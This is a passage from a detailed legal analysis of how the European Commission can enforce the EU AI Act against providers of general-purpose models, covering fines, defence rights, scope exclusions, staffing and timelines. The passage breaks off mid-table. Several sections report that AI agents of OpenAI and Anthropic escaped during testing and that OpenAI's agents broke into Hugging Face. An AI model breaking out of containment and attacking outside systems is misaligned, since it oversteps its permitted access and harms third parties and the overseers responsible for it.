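Christoph's May 2026 article in *Lawfare* gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. This is wrong, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling for all four breaches. The lower figures match those in Article 99 for giving misleading information to national authorities, which is probably where the mistake came from.

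The difference is large for both big and small providers:

| | Turnover of €20 billion | Turnover of €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent of turnover | €600 million | €3 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine under Article 101 | €600 million | €15 million |
| Maximum for refusing access, by Christoph's figures | €200 million | €7.5 million |

The actual rule sets the same maximum fine for refusing a test as for a breach. With Christoph's lower ceiling for refusals, the larger company could save up to €400 million by refusing a test that would have exposed a serious breach.

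The fixed amount makes the rule harsher for small companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15 per cent of turnover, and the percentage rises as turnover falls. The fixed and turnover-based amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. These are upper limits, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take into account binding commitments and commitments under the Code of Practice, though Article 101 doesn't specify by how much these should reduce a fine.

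The text also leaves open whose turnover counts. If the company with €100 million is a subsidiary of the one with €20 billion, the maximum is €15 million if the Commission counts only the subsidiary's turnover and €600 million if it counts the whole group's. Christoph assumes the Commission counts the whole group's, and estimates a maximum of more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. In competition law the Commission normally uses the group's turnover, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's.

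Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", fines that grow with each day of delay, but gives the Commission no clear power to impose them. Under the Digital Services Act, these payments can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day. Without them, a provider that has already paid a fine for refusing access has less reason to grant it afterwards. The Commission could start a second case if the provider still refused, but it would have to repeat the whole procedure.

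### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. Before imposing one, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, explaining what it believes the provider did wrong, and let the provider respond.

The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft of the European Commission's Evaluation Regulation allowed only 14, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). As with an access decision, the provider can ask for an extension. The Commission may ignore late replies.

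The reply can be up to 50 pages long, with up to 4,700 characters per page. That is nearly 40,000 words, which is ample for legal argument. Test logs and other evidence can go in annexes, which don't count towards the limit if they only provide evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

Under the rules on sending documents, the Commission treats a file as not received if it contains malware. This could cause trouble in a cybersecurity case, where a provider might want to submit attack code written by the model as evidence. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to correct it, so the two sides could agree on another way to present the evidence.

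To prepare its reply, the provider can ask for access to the Commission's file, but only after receiving the preliminary findings. The provider gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Most other documents are open in full only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance, and they can't share what they read with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

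Some of these documents may come from competitors, outside testers or the victim of an incident. The Commission can ask them to mark their business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If they don't, it may treat the information as not confidential. Anyone who gives the Commission documents voluntarily is deemed to accept that the provider's side may get access to them. This rule is fair to the provider, but it could discourage a small company from reporting a powerful supplier.

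A dispute over one document can easily outlast the minimum period for a reply. In this invented case, the provider's outside experts want its engineers to see test results supplied by a competitor:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider receives the preliminary findings and asks for access to the file |
| 8 March | Its outside lawyers and experts receive the unredacted documents |
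| 15 March | They ask for a version of the test results that the provider's engineers may read |
| 22 March | The competitor objects to disclosure, and the provider's 21 days end |
| 29 March | The Commission can release the results at the earliest |

The engineers would see the results a week after the deadline, even if the Commission took only a week to open the file and dealt with every later step on the same day. The results would be useful only if the Commission granted an extension.

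After reading the reply, the Commission can impose a fine or close the case by a formal decision. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing it. The scientific panel has no such right when a case begins with a qualified alert. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

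### Time limits and the courts

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Certain steps restart the five years, including a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total can't exceed ten years, excluding any time when a Commission decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

For example, if a breach ended on 1 June 2027, the Commission would normally have until 1 June 2032 to impose a fine. A request for information on 1 May 2032 would extend this to 1 May 2037. Another request in 2036 would add only one month, because the ten-year limit expires on 1 June 2037. If the provider had spent 18 months challenging a decision in court, the final date would be 1 December 2038. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period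 too.

The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means it can decide for itself what amount is right and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that challenges a fine therefore risks a higher one. This jurisdiction covers only fines. If a provider challenges an order to withdraw its model, the court can annul the order if it is unlawful but can't replace it with a milder one.

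### Whether the defence rights are sufficient

The provider's rights in fining cases are adequate for a straightforward breach, such as a missing document, but less so for a dispute about how a model behaved in a test. In competition cases, companies have at least four weeks to reply and can ask for an oral hearing. The Evaluation Regulation sets a minimum of three weeks and mentions only written observations. Nothing in it prevents the Commission from also offering a meeting, where an hour of questions between the company's engineers and the Commission's testers could clear up a technical misunderstanding that two rounds of letters had not resolved.

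The company's own engineers also can't see the full file, although they are often best able to explain an odd result. Outside technical experts can partly make up for this, but they need time to learn how the model works and can't discuss the confidential material with the engineers who built the model. The restriction makes much more sense for a competitor's secrets than for records of tests on the provider's own model.

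Those records are especially important if the Commission had the provider's logs switched off during the evaluation, because the provider may have no record of its own of what the testers did. If the Commission relies on such a test, it should give the provider the transcripts and settings, so that its engineers can repeat the test and look for mistakes. The Regulation guarantees the provider access to these records only if the preliminary findings mention them.

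The right of access to the file also excludes confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the scientific panel. EU authorities commonly protect internal papers this way, and the exclusion lets panel members speak frankly. But the panel's discussions could contain scientific evidence in the provider's favour. Suppose the panel adopts an alert by 35 votes to eight, and the eight opponents argue that the test tasks were impossible to solve. The provider would want to use the same argument but might never learn that independent experts had made it.

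The Commission can disclose such papers if it needs them to prove an infringement, but the Regulation has no similar exception for papers that would help the defence. The Commission could easily correct this imbalance by giving the provider's outside experts a summary of the panel's technical objections that doesn't reveal how anyone voted. If it withheld an objection that could have changed the outcome, the provider would have good grounds to ask the court to cancel the fine.

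None of this needs to slow urgent action, because the 21 days and access to the file apply only to fines, not to orders under Article 93 or interim measures. Even the ten working days under Article 94 can be set aside in an emergency. An order to reduce a systemic risk is likely to take longer, mainly because an evaluation must come first.

The safeguards for urgent measures are weaker than those for fines, but they may matter more to a provider. A company that earns €4 billion a year from a model in the EU would lose about €11 million in revenue for each day the model was off the market. After 55 days, the loss would exceed the €600 million maximum fine in the earlier example, and the Commission might not yet have sent any preliminary findings. Acting first is still reasonable when the danger is serious, but only if the Commission reviews the measure promptly, as promised, and lifts it once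 the provider has fixed the problem.

### The record by early December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fining proceedings, orders, binding commitments, interim measures or fines against a provider of general-purpose models, but it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc. Bloomberg's sources said the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities.

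That charge would probably fall under Article 55, so the Commission couldn't use a simple order to comply. Binding commitments on test environments and monitoring would be an obvious way to settle it, because they don't require an evaluation and both companies have reasons to avoid a long case.

A fine would probably take much longer. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, whose main duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. It first fined X in December 2025, almost two years after opening that case. At the same pace, a case against an AI company opened in January 2027 would end in late 2028, by which time the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

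## Legal limits on the powers

The Commission can use its powers only where the AI Act applies, and it must respect companies' fundamental rights when using them. No EU court had ruled on the Act's provisions for general-purpose models by early December 2026. The Commission and companies therefore have to argue from the wording of the Act and from judgments in other fields, mainly competition law.

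### Research and testing before release

Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service (both as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

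The agents of OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests, so the companies can argue that Article 2(8) covers the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," as Bot Mutiny reports. Scannell thinks that the legislators did not foresee such incidents, and that a company has hardly put an agent into service if the agent breaks out of a test.

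An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Article 2(8) doesn't contain such a rule, though the comparison is a good argument for having one. The exclusion ends when a company places its model on the market or puts a system into service. The Act defines both as forms of supply, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Court of Justice accepted in *Intel* (2017) that the Commission can apply competition law to conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, but the competition rules have no exclusion for testing. The companies' lawyers could also cite the Commission's own FAQ, which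 says that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act.

The Commission might argue that a test connected to the internet falls under Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions. That argument is also doubtful, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

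The duties of providers of models with systemic risk give the Commission a stronger argument. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, Apollo Research, 2025) notes that the Code of Practice applies these duties to a model's entire lifecycle, including the time before release. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this lifecycle begins with the main training run.

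Article 2(8) and the lifecycle duties are consistent if the Commission cannot interfere with a model still in development but can, once the model is on the EU market, examine how the provider assessed its risks during development, including during tests. No court has decided the point, but this is probably the best reading, because otherwise the word "development" in Article 55 would have almost no effect.

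This debate may not matter for some of the models. Only one of the three Anthropic models involved was unreleased. If Anthropic tested the other two after placing them on the EU market, Article 2(8) doesn't apply to those tests. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

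Timing is a separate problem for fines. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when providers already had their duties but Article 101, on fines, did not yet apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU courts apply this principle to competition fines. The Commission could more safely fine a company for failures that continued after Article 101 took effect on 2 August, or for a misleading reply to its questions.

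The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a January presentation to national officials, explains why the Commission did not propose clearer wording for the exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The Commission considered the wording broad and general enough, preferred to give practical examples in non-binding guidelines, and did not want to change basic choices about the Act's scope. The legislators left both paragraphs unchanged in July.

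### Models used only inside a company

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. According to Pistillo, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and a company could also use a model internally and never release it.

Under Article 2, a company comes under the Act if it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. For an AI system, putting it into service is enough, and that includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An internal chatbot that a company gives its staff in Dublin may therefore be subject to the rules for systems even if the model behind it is not on the market. Apollo Research also sees a case for applying the Act when staff in the EU use the output of an internal system that runs abroad.

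These arguments add little to the AI Office's testing powers, which cover models. To test an internal model under Article 92, the Office would have to show that the provider had placed it on the market. The Commission's interpretation partly helps, because it counts a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens every customer's prompts would probably qualify, but one that only helps engineers write code probably would not, even if it were the company's most capable model.

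The exclusion for scientific research adds to the doubt about whether the Act covers internal use. A company can't easily claim that research is a model's sole purpose if its legal department also uses the model. But if the company uses the model only to develop better AI, a court would have to decide whether such commercial research is "scientific". Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use unless this exclusion applies, but acknowledges that the question is open. The answer matters because the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

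Companies could take advantage of the uncertainty. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. One kind is arranging activities to fall outside the Act. For example, a company could call its best model a research tool, keep it in-house, and sell smaller models trained on its answers.

The outcome of four invented cases depends on which argument a court accepts:

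| Case | Article 2(8) alone | With lifecycle duties | With the official's effects test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market escapes during a new test | The Act applies | The Act applies | The Act applies |
| A model escapes in July, and the company releases it in the EU in September | The July test is exempt | The Commission can examine the July test from September | The Commission can act in July if the escape affects the EU |
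| A model escapes, and the company never releases it | Exempt | Still outside the Act | The Commission can act if the escape affects the EU |
| A company uses a model only to help its engineers | Probably outside the Act | Probably outside the Act | Probably outside the Act unless the model affects outsiders in the EU |

### Providers outside the EU

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A Californian company that sells API access to customers in Lisbon can't avoid an access decision by keeping its servers in Nevada. The president of the EU's General Court took a similar approach in 2024 in interim proceedings in *Nuctech*, a case about foreign subsidies. The president refused to suspend a Commission demand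 for emails that a Chinese company's European subsidiaries kept on servers in China.

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation, responds to the AI Office and must give up the role if the provider breaks its duties. The Commission can contact the representative but cannot fine it, because Article 101 provides for fines only against providers.

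If a foreign provider refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it and order it to withdraw its model. National courts in the EU can enforce the fine against the provider's assets there, which might include money that European customers owe it. US courts generally don't enforce foreign penalties. The Commission would have trouble enforcing a withdrawal order that the provider ignored, because Article 93 doesn't let the Commission order app stores or internet companies to block a model.

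These measures could be expensive enough to make a company with many European customers cooperate, but one with few might prefer to leave the EU market. It would remain liable for past breaches, but its duties wouldn't extend to new models it never offered there. The Commission would have no power to test those models, even though an escaped agent could still attack a hospital in Europe from a server on another continent. The Act might cover the attack under the official's effects test, but a company with no model on the EU market doesn't meet the Act's definition of a provider.

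A developer might also keep only its newest model out of the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company still builds the model into a product for that market, that company becomes the provider. It would have to answer the AI Office's questions, but it probably wouldn't have the training records or the weights.

### No inspections or interviews

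The powers over providers of general-purpose models are in Section 5 of Chapter IX of the Act. They are narrower than the Commission's powers in competition cases or over very large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In July 2026 the legislators gave the AI Office similar powers over some AI systems, but not over models:

| Power | Competition law | DSA | AI Act, models | AI Act, some systems |
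|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises and copy records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Question staff during an inspection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interview people who agree to it | Yes | Yes | No express power | No express power |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Order a company to keep records | No express power | Yes | No | Yes |
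| Impose daily penalties for delay | Yes | Yes | No clear power | Yes |

If the AI Office asks a company for its records of an AI agent's escape, the company could send its final report but leave out a chat in which three engineers had warned that the test environment was unsafe. In a competition case, officials could arrive unannounced, copy the chat and question the engineers. The AI Office cannot do this, so it has to trust the company to search its own files honestly, and it may never learn of the chat unless a whistleblower reports it.

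The AI Office also can't order a provider to preserve evidence. A provider that deletes its test logs after 30 days can keep doing so until it receives a request for information, unless another rule requires it to keep them. The Office should therefore request logs quickly after an incident, even if it is not yet sure what it wants to know.

An evaluation makes up for some of these gaps. The AI Office can test the model directly, while competition officials have no comparable power, and an access decision can include the servers the model runs on. But that access must serve the evaluation, so testers couldn't use it to search the company's email for evidence of negligence.

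Inspection powers would also help less than they do in many competition cases. The Commission can't inspect an office in San Francisco without the company's consent and probably the US government's. A search of a sales office in Dublin might find copies of internal reports, but the engineers and most of the evidence would often be elsewhere.

### The powers over AI systems added in July 2026

The wider powers come from the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and systems that the police provide.

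Before entering a company's premises, the AI Office must tell the national authority and, if national law requires it, get a court's permission. The national court can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but it can't question whether the investigation is necessary. If the company resists, the Office can ask the police for help. It can also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover per day on a company that refuses to submit to an inspection.

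Article 75a also gives the AI Office powers from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. They include obtaining a product under a cover identity and, if nothing else would remove a serious risk, requiring that access to a website be restricted. An undercover test of a chatbot would be valuable because the provider couldn't prepare for it, whereas an access decision gives the provider advance notice of an evaluation.

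Article 75a grants these powers for supervising systems, which limits how far the AI Office can use them to investigate the model inside a system. The Office must state the purpose of each inspection, and an ordinary chatbot has fewer duties than a model with systemic risk. A suspicion that a chatbot fails to label AI-generated images therefore wouldn't justify a search for records of hacking tests. The Office may use information from an inspection only for "the purpose of this Regulation", but this purpose arguably includes the rules for models.

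Competition cases suggest when a court might let the AI Office pursue evidence it finds while investigating something else. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may open a new inquiry into evidence found by chance during an inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), it annulled later inspections because officials had been told about a second suspected breach before the first inspection, although the decision ordering that inspection didn't mention it. If AI Office staff found a report of a model's escape while properly inspecting a chatbot, they could probably follow it up with a request under Article 91, but they probably couldn't inspect the chatbot as a pretext for finding such a report. No court has applied these rulings to the AI Act.

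### Limits on demands for weights and test records

In *Fedesa* (1990), the Court of Justice held that authorities must choose the least burdensome suitable measure. This duty is the main obstacle to demanding a copy of the weights when testers can work on the provider's servers. A demand for internal test records is easier to defend if it names the model, the type of test and the period. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a demand for information because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely after more than two years of investigation. An unexplained request for "all safety tests since 2023" could fail for the same reason.

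Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves. Under *Orkem* (1989), a company must hand over existing documents and answer factual questions, even if the answers help to prove a breach, but the Commission can't force it to admit the breach. Weights and test logs already exist, so *Orkem* gives a provider little basis for withholding them. The Commission could also ask when an agent reached the internet and who noticed. It probably couldn't demand an answer to "Why did you fail to contain your agents adequately?", because answering would mean admitting the failure, which the Commission has to prove.

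An individual who publishes a model might have more protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court held that an individual may refuse to give answers that could lead to a penalty of a criminal nature. The Court hasn't decided whether fines under the AI Act are criminal in nature, or whether a company could refuse to run a new test that might prove a breach. The Commission can avoid the second question by obtaining access to the model and running the test itself.

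Legal professional privilege protects confidential advice about a company's defence if it comes from an independent lawyer entitled to practise in the European Economic Area. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that the privilege doesn't cover advice from a company's own lawyers in a competition investigation. If a Californian company's legal department wrote a memo about an escaped agent, the Commission could probably demand it, even if American law would protect it. A company can't make its test logs privileged by sending them to a law firm. The Court has not ruled on how privilege applies under the AI Act, but it would have little reason to protect in-house lawyers' advice more under the Act than in competition cases.

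Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data. The article limits what the Commission does with weights and test records but doesn't entitle a provider to withhold them. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Court held that a company must have the chance to go to court before the Commission gives its business secrets to a complainant. It is unclear whether a provider must have the same chance before an appointed expert sees the weights, since the expert, unlike a complainant, works for the Commission.

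A provider can ask the General Court to suspend an access decision while its case is pending, but must show urgency and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The argument for such harm is stronger for model weights than for most test records, because nobody can undo the theft of a model. The Commission could weaken that argument by agreeing to leave the weights on the provider's servers.

### Whether the Evaluation Regulation goes too far

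The Commission adopted the Evaluation Regulation under powers the AI Act gives it. Article 92(6) covers "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and Article 101(6) covers the arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about border surveillance at sea, the Court held that only the legislators can grant powers that significantly interfere with fundamental rights.

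The rule on weights is the easiest to defend. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The word "including" shows that source code is only an example, and a model consists mainly of its weights. A provider could still object that the article names source code but not weights, which the legislators mention elsewhere in the Act. The Regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure is more doubtful, because a data centre is not part of the model. The Commission could defend it as a means of access, at least where testers need it to examine how the model runs.

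The rule on disabling logs is harder to justify because it lets the Commission require a provider to change its own security arrangements, which Article 92 doesn't mention. The Commission can reply that an evaluation is reliable only if the test questions stay secret, and that its Evaluation Regulation allows logs to be disabled only "to the extent necessary". A court would probably uphold the rule on that basis but could still annul a decision that required a provider to disable logs needed to detect intruders. Article 101 doesn't list a refusal to disable logs as a separate ground for a fine, so the court might also have to decide whether a provider that opens its model but keeps its logs on has failed to give access.

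Interim bans are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A ban on a model before proceedings begin is neither an arrangement for an evaluation nor a procedural safeguard in a fining case, and it can cost the provider more than a fine. Competition law and the DSA let the Commission order interim measures, which suggests that the legislators would have included that power in the AI Act if they had wanted the Commission to have it.

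The European Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation at the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its power to end infringements would otherwise be ineffective. The case is less helpful here because the Commission's text of Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model without a prior evaluation. The Commission can therefore act in an emergency without the disputed rule, and would be wise to base an urgent ban on Article 93 as well.

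No court has ruled on any of these three rules. The usual deadline for a direct challenge to the Evaluation Regulation passed in October 2026, but a provider challenging a decision can still argue that the rule behind it is invalid. A challenge to the first demand for weights or the first interim ban could therefore test whether the Regulation itself is valid.

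## Staff, time and political pressure

Even where the law clearly allows the Commission to test a model, a small staff may take so long that the developer replaces the model before the test is finished. The Commission also faces pressure from the United States government, which objects to EU fines on American technology companies.

### The AI Office's staff and budget

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 38 worked on AI safety, which includes the most advanced models, and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models, while Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told the European Parliament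 in June that the safety unit had more than 40 staff. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).

Not all of these people supervise general-purpose models full-time, because the Office has also had to supervise many AI systems since July. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the Office's contractors, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

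The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) prematurely describes the expansion as already under way. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions about 40 contract posts in the safety and compliance units during 2027, which are probably mostly the same jobs. If all 38 posts went to these two units, their combined staff would be 110.

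The policy organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the whole AI Office has today. According to Christoph, Pour Demain reasoned that the Office's projected staff and budget were too small for its coming enforcement work. Christoph adds that the Office's new responsibility for AI systems makes the problem worse, and that few outside testers are qualified to help.

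The Office has grown, though more slowly than some politicians wanted. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff at the Office and over 150 at UK AISI. Only around 30 of the Office's staff worked on implementing the AI Act, and Voss called for more than 200 the following year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the UK institute started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. Transformer links the Office's difficulties to slow hiring and a rule that staff must be EU citizens.

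These figures probably understate the difference in testing capacity. UK AISI doesn't enforce a law, so its staff can concentrate on research and tests, whereas the AI Office also has to handle complaints, draft decisions and defend them in court.

### From first suspicion to test result

This estimate runs from when members of the scientific panel first suspect a problem to when the AI Office has a test result. The rules fix very few of the periods in a case, so every duration here is an assumption except the two weeks for deciding on an alert.

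| Step | Ordinary case | Emergency | Limit in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drafts and adopts an alert | 42 days | Skipped | None |
| AI Office decides on the alert | 14 days | Skipped | Two weeks once the alert is complete |
| Provider answers a request for information | 28 days | Skipped | Set in each request |
| AI Office studies the answer | 28 days | Skipped | None |
| AI Office consults the AI Board in writing | 14 days | 3 days | None |
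| Commission chooses testers and adopts the access decision | 14 days | 4 days | None |
| Provider opens the model | 14 days | 2 days | Set in each decision |
| Testing | 56 days | 14 days | No fixed length |
| Analysis | 28 days | 5 days | None |
| **Total** | **238 days** | **28 days** | |

An ordinary case would thus take almost eight months, or six if the AI Office acted on its own suspicion instead of an alert. The 56 days for obtaining and studying the provider's answers are realistic, because the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents in October and was still assessing their replies in early December.

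Waiting for the AI Board's next meeting could add about three months, and a new call for experts could add most of a year. If a company doesn't answer the first request for information, the Commission can send a second before it imposes a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In an emergency, the AI Office can skip the alert, the request for information and any structured dialogue, as long as it is investigating a systemic risk. It can use its own staff or appoint panel members as testers. It must still consult the AI Board, and the Commission must still adopt a reasoned access decision. A two-week test would be better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. If two weeks is too long, the Commission can restrict the model without testing it.

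Leading companies released models much faster than the ordinary case would allow. OpenAI had a new leading model about every two months. Its flagship in July 2026 was GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6 Astra had followed by September and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Anthropic's interval was about two and a half months. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, then Mythos 5.1, and announced version 5.2 of both models in November.

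If the panel had begun to suspect a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol on 2 August, the day the powers began, the AI Office would have had its result on 28 March 2027. OpenAI had replaced the model twice by November. The result might still be useful, especially if it exposed poor testing methods that the company still used, but only the emergency procedure is fast enough to produce a result before the next release.

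Staff numbers also limit how many models the AI Office can test. Suppose that 18 of the safety unit's 38 people work in three teams of six, and that each team spends 14 weeks on a model, from the day the provider gives access to the end of the analysis. They could complete about 11 evaluations a year, if the Office could pay for the test runs. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic alone release about that many leading models a year. With 160 staff and the same share of testers, the Office could form 12 teams and complete about 45 evaluations a year, enough for about eight such companies. Pour Demain's figure therefore seems reasonable if the Office aims to test every important release, but high if it tests only when it has a specific concern.

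### Checking what companies declare

The AI Office has so few testers that it has to rely on companies' own statements about most models, including their training compute and safety test results.

According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain used the November open letter to call for the capacity to verify such statements, and were joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

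To check a declared amount of training compute, the AI Office could multiply the number of chips the company used by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity the training used, and the training time in seconds. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 per cent of capacity, perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is about twice the threshold for systemic risk. At 15 per cent of capacity, the total is 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

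Outsiders may be able to estimate how many chips a provider used and how long training took, but they can seldom tell how efficiently the chips ran. The AI Office would have to ask the provider for its training logs, which it could compare with electricity or rental bills. One or two specialists could probably do this in a few weeks, far fewer people than an evaluation needs.

Test results are harder to verify because someone has to run at least some of the tests again. If a company reports that its model completed 5 per cent of 1,000 dangerous tasks, the AI Office could repeat 100 of them, chosen at random. If the reported rate were right, the model would complete 15 or more of those 100 in fewer than one in 1,000 such samples. The Office would need the same model version and settings, and therefore either the company's cooperation or an access decision. Repeating the tests also wouldn't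 show whether the tasks were too easy or the methods too weak.

### Pressure from both sides

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition in digital markets. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar reaction, because most developers of the leading models are American.

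The US can also cut Europeans off from American models. In June the US administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. The models were available again from 1 July. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the restriction a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Commission did not yet have its powers, so the restriction wasn't retaliation for using them, but it showed how much European customers depend on US government decisions. The Commission also has reason to be careful with a withdrawal order, because it would take a model away from the same customers.

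According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September whether to step up regulation and were weighing the economic and geopolitical disadvantages of doing so if other countries didn't follow. The newspaper also found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

Campaigners and some politicians want the Commission to act faster. Shortly before the powers began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. Touzet wanted the AI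 Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to neglect biological risks just because no visible incident had occurred. This advice is sensible because the Office can complete so few evaluations.

The November letter went further and asked the Commission to be ready to use all its powers. Voss, who belongs to von der Leyen's German party, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

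AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the Commission says the AI Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans. Before the powers took effect, an official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen said in the autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement despite American resistance.

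*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI. By then the Commission had had the power to impose such tests for seven weeks but had not announced any. Its case for international rules would be stronger if it had test results of its own to present. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections, the Commission hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement easier.

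None of this proves that American pressure has slowed enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks and later questioned two of the best-known American developers. But such requests carry little political risk, so the first fine on an American AI company, or the first order to withdraw its model, would be a better test of how much the threats affect enforcement.

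### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission's case against X, which led to the first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives an idea of how long a case under the AI Act might take.

| Step | DSA, case against X | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
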